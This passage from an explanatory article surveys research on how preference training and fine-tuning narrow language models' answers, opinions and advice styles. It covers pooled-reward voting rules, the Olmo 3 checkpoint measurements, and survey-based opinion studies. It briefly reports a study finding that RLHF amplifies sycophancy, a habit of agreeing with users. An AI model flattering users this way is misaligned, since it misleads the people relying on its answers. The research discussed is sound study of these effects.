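Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, since even a perfectly estimated reward would include it. The noise in imitation learning, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. The same reweighting can also amplify traits other than familiarity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that it makes any trait, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, more common if high-reward answers have it disproportionately often.

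### One score for people who disagree

When there are only two answers, the majority's choice gets the higher reward, but with three or more, a single reward model has to combine many conflicting comparisons into one ranking. Researchers worked out two consequences of this in papers from 2023 and early 2024.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. Suppose people compare three responses to low turnout: making voting compulsory (A), doing nothing (B), and making election day a holiday (C).

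| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | C | B |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 10% | B | C | A |

A beats each rival with 55% of raters, so its Borda count, the average of those shares, is 0.55. C gets 45% against A and 90% against B, for a Borda count of 0.675. So if raters compare each pair equally often, C gets the highest best-fitting reward, about 0.36 above A's, although most raters prefer A to C. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model proposes C, the holiday, about 97% of the time. Preference training can therefore make a broadly acceptable compromise more common at the expense of both the majority's favourite and the minority's.

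The second result, proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), is that a model trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best model for a group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive, as its share of the raters shrinks, and as β falls.

In one experiment with film reviews, a majority of raters wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. The trained model wrote positive text but ignored the preference for brevity, even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

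Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a university admissions chatbot used mostly by people from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, but poorer users badly need the information. The pooled reward favours leaving it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

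The ranking depends on choices that developers may regard as technical. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before they fit the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the turnout example, A (compulsory voting) wins both of its contests, so it now ranks first with the same raters.

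Near-duplicates can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often generates many paraphrases of one answer as candidates. If seven of nine candidates were versions of the holiday proposal, and raters were indifferent between them, each version would have a Borda count of 0.544. Compulsory voting (A) would then come first with 0.55, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

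Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training at least produces a model that satisfies people on average. For each method, they measure the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. When the model must stay close to its starting point, this ratio can grow exponentially for RLHF and DPO with how consistently people choose the answers they like better. Nash learning from human feedback has the smallest worst-case ratio possible. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

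These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may be much easier to satisfy. Higher average satisfaction doesn't imply more variety. A beats B head to head on the 60/40 question, so Nash learning gives A every time if nothing keeps the model close to its starting point.

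## Where variety is lost in post-training, and how much of it was worth keeping

Preference training would turn a 60/40 split into 98/2 if it ran to its optimum, but developers stop earlier and combine several kinds of training. Some developers release a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, after each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see how much variety disappears at each stage.

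### Four measures of variety in long answers

For long answers, these comparisons need a measure of how similar two texts are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras use four in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

*Embedding distance* uses a small separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two answers have a similarity near 1 if they mean the same thing and near 0 if they are unrelated. The distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

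The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of answers, and they behave like the shares of distinct groups. Suppose 60 identical essays defend compulsory voting, 40 identical essays oppose it, and the two texts are unrelated. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the Vendi score is 1.96, close to the 1.92 from collision probability. But essays for and against compulsory voting discuss the same things in similar words. If their similarity is 0.9, the Vendi score drops to 1.21 and the embedding distance is only 0.05, although the split is still 60/40.

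A *contradiction score* is better suited to that disagreement. A classifier estimates how likely one answer is to follow from another and how likely the two are to conflict. The score is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly conflict. However, a confused model that contradicts itself also scores high. Karouzos and colleagues compare answers sentence by sentence in order, so two essays that make the same points in a different order can score as unrelated.

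The fourth measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all the answers, with a correction for length. It rises when a model repeats one idea in new words.

These measures can give opposite results. The table shows results on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, for two Olmo 3 models before and after post-training.

| Measure on PRISM | Base model | Think | Instruct |
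|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vendi score | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Variety tripled when measured by word sequences, but embedding distance between answers fell by 78%. The Think model's answers still conflicted with one another almost as much as the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those conflicts reflect different stances or incoherence, and they acknowledge that none of their measures identifies which perspectives a model has lost.

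### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The Olmo 3 checkpoints come from three training lineages, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lineages went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

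Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any visible reasoning before measuring. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
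|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers in a set of sixteen, fell from an average of about 3.4 across tasks in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. The sampling settings explain little of this drop. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but switching the base model from its recommended settings to theirs reduced its embedding distance by only 11%.

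Reinforcement learning changed the averages much less than the optimum for a matching reward would suggest, even though the developers used no KL penalty. One exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct lineage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to a reward that concentrated probability on the most common correct method.

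The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that the loss can be avoided, because those models had learned much less than Instruct or Think, and a model that has barely changed can be expected to keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

### The two-teacher explanation

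The Think and Instruct lineages used the same three kinds of training, so the method alone can't explain why Think lost most of its variety at SFT while Instruct lost a large share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's SFT examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that imitates a narrow mixture of answers reproduces it. Instruct's SFT data drew on more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On this account, Think had little variety left for DPO to remove, but Instruct still had some, which DPO reduced by favouring answers that were already in the majority.

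This account fits what imitation should do, but a comparison of released models can't establish it. Besides the difference in the number of teachers, Instruct's data omitted the reasoning and added examples of calling software tools. No one trained two copies of Olmo 3 that differed only in how many teachers wrote the answers.

The starting points also differed, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model. The "38% loss" is therefore the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery. For the typical task, the second round of SFT restored about 40% of the variety that the first had removed. This suggests that new data can restore variety to a model that has lost it, but it doesn't show how much variety a base model would have lost if trained on the same data.

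The results for individual tasks weaken the explanation further. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more variety than Instruct at SFT on every task, but their breakdown shows a tie on one programming test and a larger loss for Instruct on two other tasks. Instruct lost 61% and Think 52% on one of those two, WildBench, which is a set of difficult requests from real users. On PRISM, Instruct had lost 65% after SFT despite its broader sources, and both lineages finished with 22% of the base model's variety. If two-teacher data were the main reason Think ended up narrow, Instruct should have ended up more varied. The researchers accept that data composition seems to affect when variety disappears more than how much remains at the end. Their advice to use many teachers is sensible, but it still needs a controlled test.

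Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowness, by inserting an empty reasoning block so that the Think models had to answer at once. On PRISM this barely changed the embedding distance, from 0.09 to 0.10, which suggests that the narrowness is in the model's parameters and not in the format. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, so their claim that no task showed any recovery is too strong. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary 13% of the time instead of 38%, so much of the regained variety may have been bad writing.

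### Errors removed and correct answers lost

A base model's answers can differ because several are good or because many are wrong in different ways. To separate these cases, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with a checkable answer and measured embedding distance both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed mistakes, the distance across correct answers would hardly fall. They use "genuine narrowing" to mean the share of the overall drop that also appears among correct answers.

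They report that 83% of the drop was genuine on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. They put the share at 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The table compares some of these shares with the ones implied by the averages in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, all answers | Think, correct only | Genuine share, as reported | Genuine share, from the averages |
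|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 83% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 57–64% | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 38% | 65% |

The researchers' averaging method could explain small differences, but not the gap between the MBPP figures. The averages for the Instruct model imply 62%, which would leave 38% for removed errors, so the researchers may have swapped the two percentages. A separate comparison of program structure also suggests a real loss of variety. On a scale where 1 means that two correct MBPP programs share no parts, the average fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

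Calling some of these losses "genuine" is also generous. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it meets the format instructions, even if it rambles, so post-training may have removed many answers that were correct only in that sense. The base model's figure for correct answers covers only prompts it solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones.

In maths, there was little variety to lose. The base model's correct GSM8K answers amounted to 1.7 effectively different ones, compared with 1.3 for Think and 1.5 for Instruct. Even so, that variety is useful because engineers often sample many answers to a problem and keep the most common result, which works better when the attempts don't all make the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time on a single try. The RL-Zero model's correct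 answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Avoiding errors doesn't always explain why a model's answers are narrow. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe asking GPT-5.5 to name a random city and repeatedly getting "Valparaíso, Chile". They score *validity*, the total probability that a model gives to valid answers, separately from *diversity*, the effective number of valid answers it uses divided by the number that exist. A model that always names the same one of 1,000 cities has a perfect validity of 1 and a diversity of 0.001. Across 14 models, they found that a few valid continuations took most of the probability, while the rest ranked far lower, mixed in with invalid ones. Raising the temperature therefore let in many invalid answers before it recovered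 much of the missing variety. The city example doesn't show which training stage made the other cities rare.

Nobody can sort answers to a contested question this way. Some of the 78% of variety lost on PRISM was probably irrelevant or muddled text. A model used as a judge rated the finished models' answers above the base model's more than 90% of the time, but it assessed one answer at a time and would miss a view that had vanished from all the finished models' answers.

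### Several views in one longer answer

Answers can also become more alike because each now contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this and the removal of poor answers largely explain the apparent loss of variety. The model becomes less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic, since one answer now sets out views that used to appear in different ones.

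One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were about eleven times as long. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. The content the chat model left out came mostly from unhelpful answers, such as a block of computer data in reply to an ordinary question. GPT-4 also classified each answer's stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and more consistently.

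This is good evidence that answers can become more alike without readers seeing fewer views. The 78% loss on PRISM is compatible with Lake and colleagues' account, because Karouzos and colleagues' measures compare whole answers, not the views inside them.

The account doesn't extend to every kind of task, though, because one story can't contain the other stories a model might have written. On creative-writing prompts, the finished Olmo 3 models' stories were more alike, with Vendi scores falling from 6.9 to 2.6, even though a judge preferred them to the base model's 97% of the time. A solution to a maths problem could in principle show two methods, but the correct solutions also became less varied, so the removal of errors doesn't fully explain the narrowing there.

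Even on controversial questions, an answer that presents "both" sides may leave out a lot. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two checks:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all views that people support

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold four positions on compulsory voting, and an answer presents three positions, one of which nobody holds. Its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. Paraphrases of the same position count once. An answer could be labelled "both" while covering only half of the positions. Some of the controversial questions also have a right answer, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Presenting both sides of that question more often does not increase legitimate diversity.

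Later work also distinguishes covering many viewpoints from being politically neutral. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose answers represented more viewpoints tended to be somewhat less neutral, so a cautious middle position is a poor substitute for a range of views. But such results depend on the judging criterion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose judge originally rated whether a single user would feel that the whole response represented their view. This criterion often favoured one-sided answers over those that included several perspectives.

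A model can cover every view without matching the proportions in which people hold them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measured coverage and proportions separately in book reviews. When Gemini 2.5 was told to write as different kinds of reader, its reviews together covered 98% of the topics in human reviews, but the proportions still didn't quite match.

Lake and colleagues found no sign that post-training suppressed particular viewpoints, but they tested small models on two sets of English questions and relied on word overlap and GPT-4's judgement. They warn against assuming the same holds in high-stakes settings. Their comparison also doesn't cover views that the base model lacked from the start.

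### Advice that nearly always reassures

People who ask for advice often need one approach more than a survey of approaches. That may be comfort if they are in crisis, or a challenge if they are deceiving themselves. Kumar, Vold and colleagues tested whether models adjust their approach to the situation in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026). They collected 1,280 personal situations from Reddit, each with its top-rated comment, and had three leading models from late 2025 reply to the same posts.

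A judge model rated how soothing or challenging each reply was, and whether it helped the person to face the facts and make their own decision. The ratings sort replies into five "personas":

- A Healer gives constructive support.
- A Stoic gives a constructive challenge.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts people without engaging their judgement.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

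With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, 46% of the human replies were classified as Healers, compared with 91% to 99.8% of the models' replies. Kumar and colleagues convert these shares into an effective number of personas with the same entropy formula as the Vendi score. The gap between humans and models appears with every judge, though its size depends heavily on which judge is used.

| Judge | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
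|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.87 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.65 | 2.10 | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.37 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.78 |

Much of the human variety was not worth copying. By GPT-5.4-nano's labels, 41% of the human replies were Enablers or Doomers. Without those two personas, the effective number for people falls from 3.87 to 1.95, while the models range from 1.00 to 1.19. With Gemma's labels, the figures are 2.92 for people and 1.57 to 2.24 for the models. So the models do lack some constructive variety, especially challenges, but the gap is considerably smaller than in the headline figures. The labels are also rough, since GPT-5.4-nano exactly matched one researcher's hand ratings of a sample 73% of the time for how soothing a reply was, but only 47% of the time for how well it supported the person's own judgement.

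This is variety across situations, with one reply to each, so a model can have it without varying its answers to any single prompt. Kumar and colleagues also tested the Olmo 3 base model and its Instruct checkpoints, several of which Karouzos and colleagues had studied. All three judges labeled more replies as Healers after post-training. The effective number of personas fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the finished one with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but rose from 2.48 to 3.01 with Gemma. The large fall in embedding distance therefore doesn't settle whether Olmo 3 became less flexible as an adviser.

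### Imitating people, and a two-stage repair

Kumar and colleagues next tried to restore the variety by fine-tuning the Olmo 3 Instruct model on 6,610 human replies. Three versions of this training raised the effective number of personas from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies. Each situation had only one human reply, and most were selected by votes, but the replies differed enough in approach for the model to learn a human range.

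The advice itself got worse. When a person had given a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomers. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice each compared six replies to each of four situations. They ranked each imitation model above the original in only about a quarter of cases, both for what the person would want to hear and for what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitations more harmful and less honest about risks and responsibilities.

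Raters disliked a small model's imitations of Reddit advice, but they never saw the human replies, so the study doesn't show that they dislike the way people advise. It also doesn't identify what went wrong, because the wording, content and tone all changed along with the approach. Still, the result is a clear warning against treating variety as a goal in itself, since raters preferred the model without a human-like range of personas.

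The original model could challenge people constructively, but it rarely did. Where a challenge was called for, judging by the human reply, only 8% of sets of six model answers included a constructive challenge. Guidance derived from the human reply raised this to 22–23%. Kumar and colleagues therefore used the human replies to teach the model which approach to take and let it write the advice in its own words.

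Their best recipe has two stages. First, the original model writes six replies to each situation, three of them guided by an explanation of why the human reply might suit the situation. A judge selects the reply whose approach is closest to the human reply's, and the model learns to imitate it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight new replies at a time, and the judge rewards their quality without seeing the human reply. The reward covers tone, understanding, honesty, potential harm and padding.

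The model's approach matched the constructive version of the human approach in 33% of situations after the first stage and 41% after the second. When the judge thought a challenge was warranted, the finished model gave a constructive one 51% of the time, about as often as the imitation models did. It gave unwarranted challenges 6% of the time, roughly half as often as they did.

In a second blinded study, 159 raters compared advice from the repaired and original models. They expected the repaired model's advice to help more in the longer term in 56% of comparisons, and judged it closer to what the person would want to hear in about half (49.5%). They also rated it slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the judge models had predicted less harm. Nobody in either study acted on the advice, so we don't know whether the extra challenges would have helped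 the people who asked.

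## The opinions a trained model gives by default and on request

A model that defends the same position whenever someone asks a neutral question about compulsory voting may still argue well for a different one when a user asks it to. Olmo 3, for example, became much more likely to challenge people seeking advice once it received guidance that called for it. Researchers therefore measure both the *default answer*, which a model gives when the prompt names no perspective, and *steerability*, its ability to answer faithfully from a perspective it is asked to take. A narrow default does less harm if the model remains steerable.

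### Comparing a model's answers with a population's

Most measurements borrow questions from opinion polls. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question, read off the probability of each answer letter, and compare those probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, a set they named OpinionQA. Their score for each question is

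1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is how many steps along the scale answers must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always gives the next option scores 0.67, and one that always gives the option at the far end scores 0.

On this score, a model that splits its answers evenly can do better than one that always gives the majority answer. If a question divides people 60 to 40, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.60. A low score can therefore mean either that a model favors the minority view or that it gives the majority view too often.

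Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the opinions of the nine models they tested matched those of the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci matched conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774) about equally well. Its text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well, at 0.683 and 0.721, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Asking models to answer as a member of a group improved their match with that group only modestly.

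*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) introduced a similar set, GlobalOpinionQA, built from 2,556 questions in international surveys. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Naming a country shifted the answers but could produce a caricature. Asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russian respondents. To the researchers' surprise, the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, so human feedback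 does not always cause the shift seen in OpenAI's models.

### Answering as one person, or estimating the split

Later studies disagreed about how well models can represent a population. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to a confusion between two tasks. In *emulation*, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and researchers add up the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what share of people would choose each option.

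The study compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, covering the general public and six groups, including Democrats and Protestants. The emulating models answered in their own words, and a judge model matched each answer to a survey option. The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match people's.

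| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Giving all four options equal weight would produce an error of 0.271. When answering as individual respondents, all three post-trained models did worse than that, even with a high sampling temperature to encourage variety. The base models only roughly matched this baseline, though they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors. The post-trained models were usually better at estimating how people's answers were distributed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142. Post-training can therefore make a model better at describing the spread of people's opinions but worse at reproducing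 it. The two kinds of model needed different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. The exaggeration could occur because the models' answers vary too little within each group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another favour A, the groups differ by 20 percentage points, but a model that always gives each group's majority answer makes them differ by 100.

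Testing a model on individual respondents can hide this narrowing, because a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with more people than one that gives answers in the same proportions as the respondents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt that improved agreement with individuals could worsen the fit to the whole distribution. On one item, the models put between 56% and 86% of respondents in the middle category, which only 38% had chosen.

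### Which groups models match least well

Models represent some groups poorly across several studies. Santurkar and colleagues found that all their models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate about the views of people over 75, rural residents and people on low incomes. Models fine-tuned on survey data narrowed those gaps, which is consistent with the evidence that imitating many sampled answers can restore human variety. But the pattern varies, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites other work in which Generation Z was among the groups that models misportrayed most often.

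Newer models still often misjudge how opinions differ between groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6-sol, personas that varied by sex, age, education and region, and checked whether they got the direction of group differences right, for example whether men favour an option more than women do. The models were right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons. By contrast, the post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested reproduced at least roughly which groups resemble each other, perhaps because most of the groups in that study were political or ideological, and such groups differ more obviously on economic questions.

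### What reward models favour

A language model can pick up the leanings of the reward model used to train it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions and on PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a formula turned the scores into probabilities.

How closely a reward model matched people depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the seven models ranked the demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Santurkar and colleagues found almost the reverse in language models, where human feedback had moved answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

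The conversion formula may explain part of this contrast. If a reward model's scores barely differ, the formula gives every option a similar probability, and the groups whose answers are most evenly spread will match best, whatever their views. The probabilities also don't predict what a trained model would say, because preference training can greatly enlarge a small gap in reward. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt hardly changed the rewards and often made the match worse. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so current reward models may behave differently.

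Reward models can also have leanings that don't come from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Among the ten, Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher.

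Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions without post-training. The difference persisted when they trained new reward models from both families with identical data and settings. Even a perfectly representative set of judgements can therefore produce a skewed reward. If the language model and the reward model come from the same family, the skew can enter twice, through the language model's initial probabilities for each answer and through the reward.

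### When a question forces a choice

Survey questions require a model to pick an option, and its choice can depend on the wording or the order of the options. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 political statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They varied the wording to see whether the answers changed. Only six models passed at least half of the robustness tests on average.

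A forced choice also rules out a balanced answer. A model told to agree or disagree that the government should regulate companies more can't reply that both sides have good arguments. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that the left-wing lean in many studies may come from this format. When Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences on political and other topics to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model produced neutral text that covered several perspectives.

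That is a reasonable warning, but Llama 3.1 8B is a poor test of the explanation. In the forced-choice test by Weeber and colleagues, it was the only one of the six robust models without a left-wing lean on average. Its balance in open-ended text therefore can't show that the format created the lean in the other five. The format also doesn't explain all of the narrowing, since Grief-Albert and colleagues' post-trained models gave too narrow a range of answers even when they replied in their own words.

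### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of one-sided reference answers, because those models went through many kinds of training. Dierking and colleagues ran the closest controlled test. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 generated the questions, and student researchers reviewed them. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed to describe differences between national cultures.

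| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Defend your view against a team leader | Defer to the leader's judgement |
| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put individual choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Set the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and work–life balance | Value career standing and pay |
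| Long-term orientation | Favour past and present commitments | Favour persistence and thrift for later benefit |
| Indulgence | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its own sake |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, or 12 copies per model. With SFT, every reference answer in a copy's training data expressed the same pole. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Training used 1,417 questions. The other 1,536 formed the test set, which included every question about work and family, so the training questions covered neither topic.

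The multiple-choice tests measured how often the model's default answer matched the trained pole, as well as the model's steerability and recognition. To test steerability, the researchers described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. To test recognition, they asked the model which answer better expressed a stated principle. In both of these tests, a question counted only if the model answered correctly for both poles, so a model that gave the same answer regardless of the instruction would score 0, and random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first option.

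They also removed the options and asked for a few sentences. GPT-5.6-Luna rated the position in each answer from 1 to 7. On the table's adjusted scale, 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, or fully on the requested side if the prompt contains an instruction. The figures are averages over the 12 copies of Llama 3.1.

| Measure on new questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
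|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default position in free text | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Follows instructions in free text | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The first column starts at 50% and 4.00 because each dimension has two copies with opposite targets, so any initial lean cancels out. SFT eliminated nearly all multiple-choice steerability. It had fallen from 88% to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

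The effect also extended to topics absent from training. For Llama 3.1, the default answer was on the trained side for 99% of both work and family questions, and steerability was about 1%. The models had therefore learned a general preference for one pole, not a set of stored answers. Weeber and colleagues found a similar spread across languages. They used DPO on English text from party manifestos to move two models left or right, and the models' opinions shifted almost equally in German, French, Spanish and Italian.

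In free text the default also moved most of the way to the trained pole, although every training example had been multiple choice. Steerability declined far less than it had in multiple choice. When the instruction asked for the opposite pole, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still clearly on the requested side. A user who asked one of these models to argue for deferring to a leader would usually get a weaker argument for it, not an argument for the other side. Such a user would lose much less than the multiple-choice figure of 0.9% suggests.

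### Preference training, and annotators who disagree

After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) but fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). A model can therefore strongly prefer one side by default and still give the other on request. However, developers usually set β at 0.1 or less, where this experiment suggests the model is more likely to lose that ability.

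In RLHF, the default answer was on the trained side 52% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.2, 69% with β = 0.05 and 90% with β = 0.02. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of these numbers.) Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, however, the models trained with stronger penalties ended up less steerable than those with the weakest, and the decline was more closely related to the length of training than to the penalty. These results are less certain than those for SFT, because training scored whole sentences while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. Some of the trained models gave those two letters little probability, with an average of only 13% at β = 0.1.

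In the RLHF experiment, Dierking and colleagues also tested sampled judgements by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions, which amounts to asking one random person per question in a population split 75/25. The reward models still gave the majority's side the higher score on at least 92% of training questions. With β = 0.001, the default was on the majority's side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the judgements were unanimous, so the minority's judgements did not make the default less one-sided. With a 55/45 split, the reward models could barely distinguish the two sides, and the default was on the majority's side 70% of the time. This is good experimental support for the argument that fair sampling alone can't stop preference training from enlarging a majority.

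### Won't argue the other side, or can't identify it

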